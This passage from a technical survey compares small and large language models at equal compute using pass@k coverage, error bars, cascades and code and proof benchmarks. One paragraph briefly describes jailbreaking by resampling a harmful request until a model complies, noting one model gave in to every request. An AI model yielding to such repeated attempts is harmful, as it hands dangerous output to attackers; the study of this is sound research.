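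*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) recomputes coverage on MATH from the Llama-3 samples that Brown and colleagues released. The 70B model reached 80.7% with 16 samples and 96.9% with 1,000, while the 8B model reached 66.9% and 93.3%. Brown and colleagues also report 82.9% for the 8B model at 100 samples and 98.4% at 10,000. Interpolating between these points on a logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate that the 8B model needs about 78 samples to match 16 from the 70B model, and about 5,000 to match 1,000. In both cases it needs about five times as many samples, but the 70B model uses nearly nine times as much arithmetic. This fits Brown and colleagues' finding that the 8B model was ahead on MATH at every FLOP budget.

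Where this pattern holds, the small model needs a fixed multiple of the large model's samples to match its success rate. If that multiple is below the ratio of the large model's compute per sample to the small model's, the small model is the better choice at every compute budget. If it is above, the large model is. The pattern fails in the invented benchmark with 30 problems that the 7B model never solves, and there the better choice changes with the budget.

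The pattern can fail in practice. Taking more samples doesn't help a model that solves nothing, like Pythia on CodeContests. Training can also change a curve's shape. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass an automatic check, one-shot accuracy can rise while coverage at 256 samples falls.

Models from different developers may not improve at the same rate as the number of samples grows. *VeriContest* (2026) tested newer models on 200 problems that require proofs about programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 10.0% with one attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6.5%, but both reached 21.5% with ten attempts. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 2.5% to 6.5%. Claude's lead over Gemini at one attempt was only seven problems, so chance may explain part of the difference between their curves. Researchers should still measure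 each model's coverage at several sample counts instead of assuming that all models improve at the same rate.

### Why an average of exponentials looks like a power law

On a single problem, the chance that k samples all fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, shrinks exponentially. With p = 0.2 it is 11% after 10 samples and about two in ten billion after 100. Yet the average over a benchmark usually falls much more slowly, as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in samples divides the unsolved share by roughly the same factor. (When coverage is high, Brown and colleagues' formula is a power law too, since the unsolved share is then approximately −a × kᵇ.)

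Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the fact that some problems are much harder than others. The model solves easy problems within a few samples, so after many samples nearly all the remaining failures come from very hard ones. How quickly the average failure rate falls depends on how many very hard problems there are.

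If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average unsolved share after k samples is exactly 1/(k + 1), or 9% after 10 samples, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. After 100 samples, more than 99% of the remaining failures come from problems with a success rate below 5%. More generally, if the share of problems with a success rate below x shrinks in proportion to xᵇ as x approaches zero, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. With b = 0.5, cutting the unsolved share tenfold takes 100 times as many samples. Schaeffer and colleagues prove this general result and, under mild conditions, its converse, that a power law in the average requires such a tail of hard problems.

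Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on Pythia's MATH results and on data from jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries many versions of a harmful request until a model complies. The failure rate fell exponentially with the number of samples for each individual problem or request, while the average failure rate across them followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception, but one consistent with the explanation. It gave in to every request within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a wide range of difficulty.

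Because problems differ in difficulty, one-shot accuracy alone also cannot predict coverage. Codex solved the three problems with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which average 0.36. Putting that average into 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ predicts 99% coverage with ten samples, but the true figure is 63%. Bay and Yearick prove that this calculation overestimates coverage whenever problems differ in difficulty. Two models with the same one-shot accuracy can therefore gain very different amounts from repeated sampling.

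### Predicting coverage beyond the samples drawn

Drawing 10,000 samples for every problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict coverage at large k from far fewer. The most common method fits a straight line to the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes and extends it. Kazdan and colleagues found that this often predicts coverage above 100%. The fitted points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and their noise varies with k. The early part of a curve can also have a different slope from the later part.

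They instead model the spread of difficulty directly, assuming that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1. Their method finds the parameters that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, then calculates coverage at any k. It also draws more samples from the hardest problems by always sampling next from those with the fewest successes so far. On results with 10,000 samples per problem, its predictions came closest to the measured coverage across the models and datasets they tried.

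In one simulated test with 64 problems and 256 total samples, the typical error at k = 1,000 was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier method with samples divided evenly among the problems. The test was favourable because the simulated success rates were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution.

Every method needs an assumption of this kind. Singh and Singh prove that the pooled success counts from n samples per problem do not generally determine coverage for any k above n, however many problems there are. Suppose a model has a 0.2% success rate on one problem and can never solve another. With 16 samples, the first yields no successes 97% of the time, so the two look nearly identical. With 1,000 samples, the model would solve the first 86% of the time. Adding more problems gives a more accurate count of those with no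 successes but does not show how many of them are solvable.

Using Brown and colleagues' data, they calculated the range of coverage at 1,000 samples that would be consistent with 16 or 64 samples per problem, even if there were an unlimited number of similar problems:

| Model and benchmark | Coverage at 1,000 samples | Range consistent with 16 samples | Range consistent with 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
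| Llama-3 8B, MATH | 93.3% | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% |
| Llama-3 70B, MATH | 96.9% | 92.5–100.0% | 96.8–96.9% |
| Llama-3 70B, GSM8K | 99.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3 70B, CodeContests | 28.7% | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% |

With 16 samples per problem, the ranges for the two models on MATH overlap, so it is unclear from the data which would be ahead at 1,000 samples. With 64, the ranges are narrow in these four cases, but Singh and Singh warn that this depends on the exact spread of difficulty. Real benchmarks also have a limited number of problems, which adds uncertainty.

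Singh and Singh also checked beta-distribution forecasts made from 64 samples per problem. The forecasts underestimated coverage by about 2 points for the 8B model on MATH, 1 point for the 70B model on MATH, and 4 points on CodeContests. The gap between the two models on MATH is under 4 points, so errors of this size matter. On GSM8K the forecast was only 0.2 points too high, but it understated the remaining failures by a factor of more than 85, because nearly all of them came from a single problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000. They recommend drawing at least k samples to report coverage at k, and presenting coverage at any larger number of samples as a forecast that depends on its assumptions.

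### Error bars for a comparison

Brown and colleagues' MATH results come from 1.28 million answers per model to only 128 problems. The main uncertainty is whether another 128 problems would give a similar result. Treating every answer as independent would make the standard error 100 times too small for a model that always solves some problems and never solves the rest. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore calculates standard errors from one score per problem.

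Both models should answer the same problems, and the analysis should use the difference between their scores on each one. Suppose each model solves about 80% of 128 problems. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 128), or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference between the two scores is about ±9.8 points if the models answered different problems, but ±6.9 points if they answered the same ones and their results have a correlation of 0.5. Halving the interval takes four times as many problems, and extra samples per problem cannot substitute for them.

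For compute-matched comparisons, a convenient method is the paired bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the problems:

1. For each problem, calculate each model's coverage at the number of samples its budget buys.
2. Draw a new set of the same number of problems at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Using this same set for both models, calculate the difference in average coverage.
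4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The statistical appendix to *Concise-9B* (2026) describes this procedure with 10,000 repetitions. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, where a formula is enough, but recommends it for complicated estimates. These include the number of small-model samples needed to match one large-model answer and the budget at which two curves cross. The same resampled problems can give an interval for either.

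If the interval includes zero, the data show neither that the models differ nor that they perform equally well. *Concise-9B* treats two systems as equivalent only when the whole 90% interval for their difference lies within a margin stated in percentage points. With only 128 problems, a claim that two models are within two or three points of each other will usually fail that test.

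## Working out where the advantage changes hands

Coverage curves show which model leads at the budgets researchers have measured. A calculation for a single problem with a perfect checker helps explain why the lead changes and when it cannot change.

### One problem has one winner

Let p_small and p_large be the two models' chances of solving the problem with one sample. With the budget for one large-model answer, the large model fails with probability 1 − p_large. The small model draws r samples, where r is the cost ratio, and fails only if all of them are wrong. The small model is the better choice when

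(1 − p_small)ʳ < 1 − p_large

or, solved for the small model's success rate, when p_small > 1 − (1 − p_large)¹ᐟʳ. With r = 10, the thresholds are:

| Large model's success rate | Small model's must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.206 |
| 0.99 | 0.369 |

If the large model solves a problem half the time, the small model can match it with ten samples that each have a 1 in 15 chance of being right. On easier problems, the small model's success rate per sample must be a larger fraction of the large model's, because many of the ten samples only repeat an earlier success.

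On a single problem, the same model leads at every compute budget. If the budget covers B large-model answers, the failure rates are (1 − p_small)ʳᴮ for the small model and (1 − p_large)ᴮ for the large one. These are the two sides of the original inequality raised to the power B, which does not change which side is smaller.

Equivalently, the small model matches one large-model answer after ln(1 − p_large) / ln(1 − p_small) samples, and it wins if this number is below r. Rounded up, the number is the recovery count, K_rec, which Galanti and colleagues measure for whole benchmarks.

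### How a mixture of problems produces a crossover

One sample from the large model may be worth five from the small model on one benchmark problem and 50 on another. In an invented benchmark with r = 10, half the problems are ordinary and half are hard. The small model solves ordinary problems with probability 0.3 per sample and hard ones with probability 0.001. The large model solves ordinary problems with probability 0.6 and hard ones with probability 0.05.

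One large-model sample is worth 2.6 small-model samples on an ordinary problem and 51 on a hard one, but it always costs ten. The small model therefore wins on the ordinary half at every budget and the large model wins on the hard half. Over the whole benchmark, the lead changes:

| Budget, in large-model answers | Small model alone | Large model alone | Ten small samples, the rest large |
|---|---|---|---|
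| 1 | 0.491 | 0.325 | – |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.469 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| 4 | 0.520 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 0.548 | 0.701 | 0.688 |

The small model solves 97% of the ordinary problems within ten samples, so further samples add little, and the large model takes the lead between its second and third answers.

The small model needs 3 samples to match one large-model answer, 8 to match two, 82 to match three and 513 to match ten. The number of small samples needed per large one therefore rises from 3 to 51, passing the cost ratio of 10 between two and three large-model answers. It would stay constant if the two models' coverage curves had the same shape. Hassid and colleagues found a crossover in the same direction on APPS, where the 7B Code Llama kept up with larger models at small budgets and fell slightly behind at larger ones.

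For any benchmark, the small model's lead at budget B is the average over problems of (1 − p_large)ᴮ − (1 − p_small)ʳᴮ. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, studied this difference for pairs of equal-sized models (r = 1), each pairing an original model with a version that had gone through further reinforcement learning. On 1,060 competition problems, one trained model with 1.5 billion parameters was reliably ahead of its original at up to 10 samples and reliably behind from 61 samples onward.

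A few problems caused the reversal. Training helped on most hard problems, but on 2–3% of those the original model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. The original model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 samples, while another trained model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Such splits can decide which model leads at large budgets.

Yang also shows that a plotted crossover can easily mislead, because estimates at neighbouring sample counts reuse the same answers. Separate error bars at each point therefore cannot establish that the lead changed. Yang requires a confidence band that covers the whole curve at once and lies above zero at some budget and below zero at a larger one. Of nine public trained models tested at the usual length limits, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None met it after a correction for the number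 of tests.

A limit on answer length could by itself create or hide a crossover. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the original model hit the limit in 31% of its answers and the trained one in 12%, and the curves did not cross. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, few answers were cut short and the curves crossed. The same problem can arise when a small model writes longer answers than a large one.

### When the selector makes mistakes

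With an imperfect selector, the leading model can depend on the compute budget even for a single problem. Suppose the small model solves a programming problem with probability 0.2 and the large model with probability 0.6, again with r = 10. With a perfect checker, the small model leads at every budget, because ten of its samples all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, while one sample from the large model fails with probability 0.4.

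Suppose the tests accept every correct program but also let through one wrong program in ten, and the system returns the first program that passes. Of the small model's programs that pass, only 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 71%, are correct, compared with 94% for the large model. Extra samples cannot raise accuracy above these limits. With a budget of one large-model answer, the small model is right 69% of the time and the large model 60%. With a budget of two large-model answers, the small model reaches its limit of 71%, while the large model is right 82% of the time.

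Some wrong programs pass the tests, as Hendrycks and colleagues found when they checked APPS by hand. Brown and colleagues found that the accuracy of voting stops rising long before coverage does.

### Spending the budget on both models

In the two-class example, the best use of a compute budget equal to three large-model answers is ten small samples and two large ones. This mix solves 55.1% of the problems, compared with 53.9% for three large samples and 51.5% for 30 small ones. The ten small samples use as much compute as one large answer and solve nearly all the ordinary problems, leaving the two large samples for the hard ones.

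The mixture helps only near the crossover. At a budget of four, the large model alone is slightly better (58.0% against 57.5%), since four large samples solve 97% of the ordinary problems and the ten small ones add little. A budget of one can't be split, and the small model does better.

*Scaling LLM Inference Efficiently with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general method. Its example has two problems and two configurations (choices of model, temperature and so on). The first configuration solves one problem 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and the second does the reverse. Ten samples from either configuration solve 37.3% of the problems on average, but five from each solve 43.8%.

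Their algorithm first draws 50 samples from each configuration on a set of training problems to estimate success rates. The chance that a mixture fails on a problem is the product of the failure chances of all its samples, so the algorithm can predict the coverage of any mixture. It starts from a random mixture, moves a single sample from one configuration to another whenever that raises predicted coverage, and stops when no move helps. If fractions of a sample were allowed, it would always find the best mixture, because the problem would then be convex, meaning that a mixture no small change can improve is the best one overall.

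On 205 LiveCodeBench problems, with three models, several temperatures and two programming languages, the results were:

| Samples per problem | Best single configuration | Even split over all configurations | Learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.9% | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| 8 | 57.3% | 73.3% | 75.4% |
| 512 | 70.2% | 88.9% | 87.7% |

The learned mixture reached 72.0% with four samples, more than the best single configuration reached with 512. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 128 times less compute, but they counted samples, and samples from different models use different amounts of compute. They suggest weighting each configuration's samples by the compute they use, which leaves the problem convex, but did not test this on models of very different sizes.

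Mixing did not always help this much. On LiveBench, a set of questions on mathematics, reasoning, language and data analysis, the learned mixture beat the best single configuration by 3.5 points with two samples, but both scored 83.0% with 256. An even split did much worse than the best single configuration at small budgets. The algorithm's advantage disappeared when it could use only one model, so most of the gain came from models failing on different problems. A small and a large model from the same family may fail on many of the same problems.

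### Stopping at the first success

So far each model has spent its whole budget. With a checker, a system can instead test every sample as it arrives and stop at the first correct one. If each sample succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p samples on average, so the expected cost is the cost of one sample divided by p. The small model costs 1/r as much per sample, so it is cheaper when

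r × p_small > p_large

*When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) proves that limiting the number of tries does not change this comparison. With at most K tries, the expected number of tries is (1 − (1 − p)ᴷ) / p, and the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Dividing the first by the second gives the average number of tries per success, which is again 1/p for any K. The limit does affect how often the system solves the problem.

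This condition is easier for the small model to meet than the fixed-budget one. With r = 10, the small model needs a success rate above 0.05 when the large model's is 0.5, and above 0.09 when it is 0.9. At a fixed budget, the thresholds are 0.067 and 0.206. If p_small is 0.15 and p_large is 0.9, the large model wins at a fixed budget of one large-model answer, solving the problem 90% of the time against 80% for ten small samples. But when both models keep trying until they succeed, the small model uses the compute of 0.67 large-model answers on average and the large model uses 1.11. The small model benefits from stopping at its first correct sample, whereas with a fixed budget it generates all ten even when the second is correct.

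The saving requires sampling answers one at a time or in small groups. Generating ten at once is faster on an idle chip, but it uses the compute for all ten.

#### Averages that hide the hard problems

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, used the same ratio, in dollars, to compare commercial models. They found that inexpensive models were the best value for simple arithmetic and word problems, large general models for questions that need specialist knowledge, and reasoning models for hard mathematics. Because the ratio is infinite on any problem that a model never solves, they added the option of paying a human expert, which caps the cost of each problem.

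Average accuracy is as poor a guide to the compute needed to solve a problem as it is to coverage. In the two-class example, the small model's one-shot accuracy is 15% and the large model's is 32.5%. Dividing compute per answer by accuracy makes the small model look 4.6 times more efficient. But solving every problem takes the small model, on average, as much compute per problem as 50 large-model answers, while the large model needs only 10.8 answers, so the large model is 4.6 times more efficient. The two factors match only because of the numbers chosen. Nearly all of the small model's compute goes to the hard problems, where it needs 1,000 tries.

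#### Trying the small model first

A system can avoid that problem with a cascade, which starts with the small model and switches to the large one after a few failures. If the user would otherwise keep asking the large model until it succeeds, one small-model try uses 1/r as much compute as a large-model answer and has a p_small chance of saving the 1/p_large answers the large model would need on average. The try reduces expected compute when r × p_small > p_large, the same condition as before. If the user would ask the large model only once, the try reduces expected compute when p_small > 1/r.

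In the two-class example, stopping at the first success gives the following results:

| Schedule | Average cost, in large-model answers | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 small samples | 1.65 | 51.5% |
| Up to 3 large samples | 2.21 | 53.9% |
| Up to 10 small, then up to 2 large | 1.64 | 55.1% |

The cascade solves slightly more problems than the large model alone and costs about 25% less.

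In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) simulated a cascade from recorded runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The small model, GLM-4.7-Flash (30B parameters), solved 62% of the easy tasks, 36% of the medium ones and 2% of the hard ones. The large model, GLM-4.7 (355B), solved 77%, 68% and 36%. The cascade gave each task to the small model for up to two hours, and restarted it on the large model if that attempt failed.

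On the 466 tasks with complete records, the cascade used 2,160 GPU-hours, against 2,585 for the large model alone, a saving of 16.4%. On the easy tasks it saved 33.5%. This implies that a small-model attempt on an easy task used somewhat more than a quarter of the compute of a large-model attempt, assuming the large model would have used an average amount on the tasks the small model failed. By the rule above, the small model would need to solve about 28% of tasks for the cascade to break even on compute. Its solve rate was well above this on easy tasks (62%), slightly above it on medium tasks (36%) and far below it on hard tasks (2%). On the medium and hard tasks together, the cascade saved only about 8.5%.

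Zhou and colleagues used the benchmark's own grading tests to decide when to switch models, and a real user would not have those tests. The cascade roughly doubled the average time per task, from 42 to 85 minutes. It solved 73.4% of tasks and the large model alone solved 71.2%, but the cascade had up to two attempts at each task while the large model had one, and each model ran only once per task. A simulated router that knew each task's difficulty in advance and sent hard tasks straight to the large model saved 17.9%, only slightly more than the cascade.

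A problem that a model fails several times is probably a hard one. In the preliminary report *Escalate on Failure*, Hudes (2026) gave one coding model up to ten quick tries at each of 225 programming exercises. The model solved 196 exercises in the first three tries and only nine more in the next seven. When it switched after two to four quick tries to a slower mode, in which it reasons at length, it solved 215 to 222, depending on the schedule. In one run, the first slow try solved nine of the 24 remaining exercises. The tries were not independent samples, because the model saw the test output from its earlier failures. The extra solutions also took more time.

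Without a checker, the system has to estimate whether the small model's answer is good enough. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, 2025) identifies the quality of that estimate as the critical factor in whether such schemes work. *BEST-Route* (Ding, 2025) trains a router to predict each question's difficulty and choose both the model and the number of samples, and reports savings of up to 60% with less than a 1% drop in performance.

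### What moves the crossover

A higher cost ratio favours the small model, but it may barely move the crossover. In the two-class example, the lead changes at a budget of between two and three large-model answers for any ratio from 5 to 20. By then the small model has solved almost all the ordinary problems, so doubling its samples adds little. But at more extreme ratios one model leads at every budget, the large model below 2.6 and the small model above about 51.

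The curves cross only if the large model's advantage grows with difficulty. If one large-model sample were worth the same number of small-model samples on every problem, the curves would never cross, however much the problems varied in difficulty. They cross when that number is below the ratio of the models' compute per sample on some problems and above it on others, and they cross earlier when more problems are in the second group. If hard problems make up 10% of the two-class benchmark instead of 50%, the lead changes at a budget of between four and five large-model answers. At 90%, it changes between one and two.

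Longer tasks favour the large model. Siraj and Barbati consider tasks with many steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one at 99% completes it 82% of the time. If the first model uses a tenth as much compute per step, its advantage per completed 20-step task is about fourfold rather than tenfold. The advantage disappears at ln(10) / ln(0.99 / 0.95), or about 56 steps. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. Tests of 15 open models on two artificial tasks compared energy and other resource use, and the predicted task length fell within the observed range for 72 of 88 crossovers. At 20 steps, a 3B model used a tenth as much energy per completed task as a 27B model, but at 100 steps a 1.7B model used almost four times as much as an 8B model.

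The small model's coverage can't exceed the share of problems it has some chance of solving, so the large model is ahead once its own coverage passes that share, if not earlier. At small budgets, it hardly matters whether the small model's success rate on the other problems is zero or one in a thousand. In the two-class example, the crossover stays between two and three answers when that rate is set to zero.

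That makes the ceiling hard to measure. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five inexpensive models 30 command-line tasks. With one attempt per task, four of them solved none, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13. A model that fails all 30 could have an average success rate of zero, but it could also have one of about 9%. If that 9% were spread evenly over the tasks, repeated attempts could solve many of them.

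## When a checker exists: code and proofs

With a perfect checker, a comparison at equal compute depends only on the models' relative compute per sample and their coverage curves. Programming and formal proof come closest to having such a checker. In both, the small model wins some comparisons and loses others, and the published results are detailed enough to estimate where the lead changes.

### Code Llama at equal arithmetic and equal time

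Hassid and colleagues tested Code Llama at 7B, 13B, 34B and 70B on five sets of problems: HumanEval, 500 problems from MBPP, and the introductory, interview and competition levels of APPS. They drew 2,000 samples per problem from the 7B model and 200 from the 70B model on HumanEval and MBPP, and half as many on APPS.

Besides counting arithmetic operations, they timed each model on a machine with eight A100 chips while it generated about 1,000 answers, with the batch size tuned to each model. The last two columns below show how many whole samples each model can generate with the compute used for one 70B sample.

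| Model | Relative arithmetic | Seconds for about 1,000 answers | Relative time | Samples at equal arithmetic | Samples at equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.00 | 395 | 1.00 | 10 | 14 |
| 13B | 1.95 | 667 | 1.69 | 5 | 8 |
| 34B | 5.08 | 2,994 | 7.58 | 2 | 1 |
| 70B | 10.41 | 5,605 | 14.19 | 1 | 1 |

The two largest models took longer than the amount of arithmetic they do would predict. A likely reason is that a 13B model fits on one A100 and a 70B model does not, so the 70B model has to run across several chips, which spend time exchanging data. Comparing models at equal time therefore favours the small ones more than comparing them at equal arithmetic does.

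Hassid and colleagues published coverage at selected sample counts, such as 4 and 16. Estimating the values in between gives the results for a budget of one 70B answer, accurate to about a percentage point:

| Benchmark | 70B, 1 sample | 7B, 10 samples (equal arithmetic) | 13B, 5 samples (equal arithmetic) | 7B, 14 samples (equal time) | 13B, 8 samples (equal time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 46.7% | 62% | 60% | 67% | 67% |
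| MBPP | 57.3% | 67% | 65% | 70% | 69% |
| APPS introductory | 22.6% | 19% | 25% | 22% | 29% |
| APPS interview | 5.5% | 4.8% | 6.7% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| APPS competition | 1.7% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% |

On HumanEval, four samples from the 7B model beat one from the 70B model (48.9% against 46.7%) with about 40% of the arithmetic. On introductory APPS problems, the 7B model needs about 16 samples to beat the 70B model (23.0% against 22.6%), but equal arithmetic allows only ten and equal time only 14. The 13B model beats it with four samples (23.1%), and equal arithmetic allows five.

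#### What happens as the budget grows

The table gives the number of small-model samples needed to match several samples from the 70B model, divided by the number of 70B samples, calculated from the same published figures. The 7B model is ahead where this ratio is below 10.4 at equal arithmetic or 14.2 at equal time. For the 13B model, the thresholds are 5.3 at equal arithmetic and 8.4 at equal time.

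| Benchmark | Small model | Matching one 70B sample | Matching 4 | Matching 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7B | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| HumanEval | 13B | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| MBPP | 7B | 4.0 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| MBPP | 13B | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| APPS introductory | 7B | 15 | 27 | over 31 |
| APPS introductory | 13B | 3.8 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| APPS interview | 7B | 13 | 25 | over 31 |
| APPS interview | 13B | 3.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
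| APPS competition | 7B | 17 | 21 | 28 |
| APPS competition | 13B | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

The number of small-model samples needed to match each 70B sample rises with the budget in nearly every row, as happens when the large model's advantage is greatest on the hardest problems. On introductory and interview problems, the 13B model leads against four samples from the 70B model. Against 16, it trails at equal arithmetic but is still narrowly ahead at equal time. On HumanEval and MBPP, both small models keep their lead. Even against 64 samples from the 70B model, the 7B model needs only 6.6 samples for each 70B sample on HumanEval and 7.2 on MBPP.

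Hassid and colleagues could not tell whether the 70B model would eventually overtake the smaller models on those two benchmarks or whether all the models would level off together. Going much further would have taken a lot of compute, since drawing 1,000 samples from the 7B model for each of the 5,000 APPS problems took about 20 days on eight A100s.

A problem of a given difficulty may need a model of some minimum size. Single-sample accuracies on competition problems support a milder version of this. When successes are rare, the number of samples a small model needs to match one sample from a larger model is roughly the ratio of their success rates. The 70B model solves 1.7% of competition problems with one sample, the 13B model 0.6% and the 7B model 0.1%, so the 13B model needs about three samples and the 7B model about 17. Moving from 7B to 13B roughly doubles the compute per sample but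 raises the success rate sixfold. For hard problems, the best model to sample repeatedly may therefore be a medium-sized one.

Hassid and colleagues got similar results with Llama-3 on the two benchmarks where they tried it. On HumanEval, the 8B model needed about three times as many samples as the 70B model to match it, whether the 70B model drew 4, 16 or 64, so the 8B model's compute advantage did not shrink. On MBPP, the ratio rose from 3.8 when the 70B model drew one sample to 8.1 when it drew 64, close to the 8.75 at which the two models use equal compute.

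On HumanEval and MBPP, repeated samples from the small models also did at least as well as one greedy answer from a large model. This advantage depended on the tests. When Hassid and colleagues ranked the 7B model's programs by probability instead of testing them, the result was worse than one greedy answer from a larger model.

### Other tasks with Llama-3, and a comparison by price

Brown and colleagues compared Llama-3 8B and 70B at equal FLOPs. The 8B model did better at every budget on MiniF2F-MATH, GSM8K and MATH, but the 70B model was almost always ahead on CodeContests. MiniF2F-MATH and CodeContests both have automatic checkers, so having a checker does not by itself determine which model does better.

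Part of the 8B model's success on MiniF2F-MATH may come from the length of the prompt. Brown and colleagues put five worked proofs in each prompt, limited each answer to 200 tokens, and counted the compute for reading the prompt once per problem. If we assume that the prompt is 1,500 tokens long and every answer reaches the limit, one 70B answer takes 238 trillion FLOPs by the simple rule. The 8B model uses 24 trillion FLOPs to read the prompt and 3.2 trillion to write each answer, so it can produce 66 samples with the same compute instead of nine. With the compute for ten 70B answers, it can produce about 15 samples per 70B answer. On CodeContests, answers could be up to 1,024 tokens long, which reduces this effect.

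In Brown and colleagues' price comparison on SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the bugs with five attempts per bug, for $10.80 in total, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with one attempt per bug, for $51. DeepSeek's advantage would be larger at equal spending, since $51 would have bought about 23 DeepSeek attempts per bug. DeepSeek solved 56% with 250 attempts, and fitting their coverage formula to the results at five and 250 attempts gives about 40% at 23.

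The 56% also beat the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system of the time, but that comparison is less fair. At $0.0072 each, 250 attempts cost $1.80 per bug, about as much as ten attempts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Brown and colleagues ran only once on each bug. They also identified the successful attempts using the benchmark's own tests, which a real developer would not have.

### A 7B prover against a 671B prover

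In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person writes a theorem as a formal statement and a model writes a proof. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The usual benchmark, MiniF2F, has 488 formal statements, mostly from high-school competitions, and 244 of them form the test set.

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, trained provers of 7B and 671B and reported their coverage on the test set at the same sample counts:

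| Samples per problem | 7B | 671B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 61.9% |
| 32 | 75.6% | 82.4% |
| 1,024 | 79.9% | 86.6% |
| 8,192 | 82.0% | 88.9% |

The gap widens from about 3 points to 7, and Ren and colleagues conclude that the larger model makes better use of extra samples. However, the table does not compare the models at equal compute. The 671B model has 96 times as many parameters, but it is a mixture of experts based on DeepSeek V3 and uses only 37B of them for each token. Its answers on this benchmark are also longer, averaging 6,752 tokens against 4,489 for the 7B model. At two FLOPs per active parameter per token, and leaving out attention and the prompt, one answer takes about 500 trillion FLOPs from the 671B model and 63 trillion from the 7B model, or about 8 times as much compute.

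At that ratio, the 7B model is ahead for small budgets. For the compute of one 671B answer, it can draw eight samples, which by interpolation solve about 69% of the problems, against 61.9% for the 671B model. The 671B model takes the lead at a budget of very roughly ten of its own answers. By 32 answers, it solves 82.4%, while the 7B model, with about 255 samples, solves about 78%. At 1,024 answers, the 671B model solves 86.6% and the 7B model, with about 8,192 samples, solves 82.0%, a figure that requires no interpolation.

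The large model's advantage is clearer on harder problems. Assuming the same compute ratio, 128 samples from the 671B model take about as much compute as 1,024 from the 7B model. With these sample counts, the 671B model proves 33.6% of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook exercises, and the 7B model proves 29.6%. On PutnamBench, which is drawn from a difficult contest for university students, the 671B model proves 33 of 658 problems and the 7B model proves 11.

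At the same precision, the 671B model needs almost a hundred times as much memory for its weights as the 7B model, so only the 7B model fits on a single chip.

#### Newer small provers that beat the 671B model

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B prover that beat the 671B model at equal sample counts. With 32 samples, the 8B prover solved 84.6% of the MiniF2F test problems and the 671B model solved 82.4%. With 8,192 samples, the 8B prover solved 90.2% and the 671B model solved 88.9%.

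Lin and colleagues describe their model as about 80 times smaller than the 671B model, but its 8B parameters are only 4.6 times fewer than the larger model's 37B active parameters. The 8B model's answers were limited to 30,000 tokens. By the simple rule, an answer of that length would take about 480 trillion FLOPs, slightly less than the 671B model's average answer. Attention would add to that figure, but the 8B model's average answer is presumably well below the limit. At equal compute, the 8B model could therefore probably draw at least as many samples as the 671B model, and it performed better with the same number.

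The two models also differ in their training, so this does not show that sampling can replace size. The 8B model came later and was trained partly on proofs that the 671B model had written. Lin and colleagues also ran the 671B model on 144 H100 chips to generate examples of corrected proofs. Part of the small model's ability thus comes from compute used to run the large one.

Lin and colleagues also trained a 32B model by the same method, so comparing it with their 8B model is a better test of size alone. The 32B model proved 88.1% of the problems with 32 samples each. The 8B model needed about 1,300 samples to match that, roughly 40 times as many. If the two models' answers are equally long, each 32B sample takes only four times as much arithmetic, so the 32B model reached that score with about a tenth of the arithmetic. Their comparison starts at 32 samples, so it doesn't show whether the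 8B model leads at smaller budgets.

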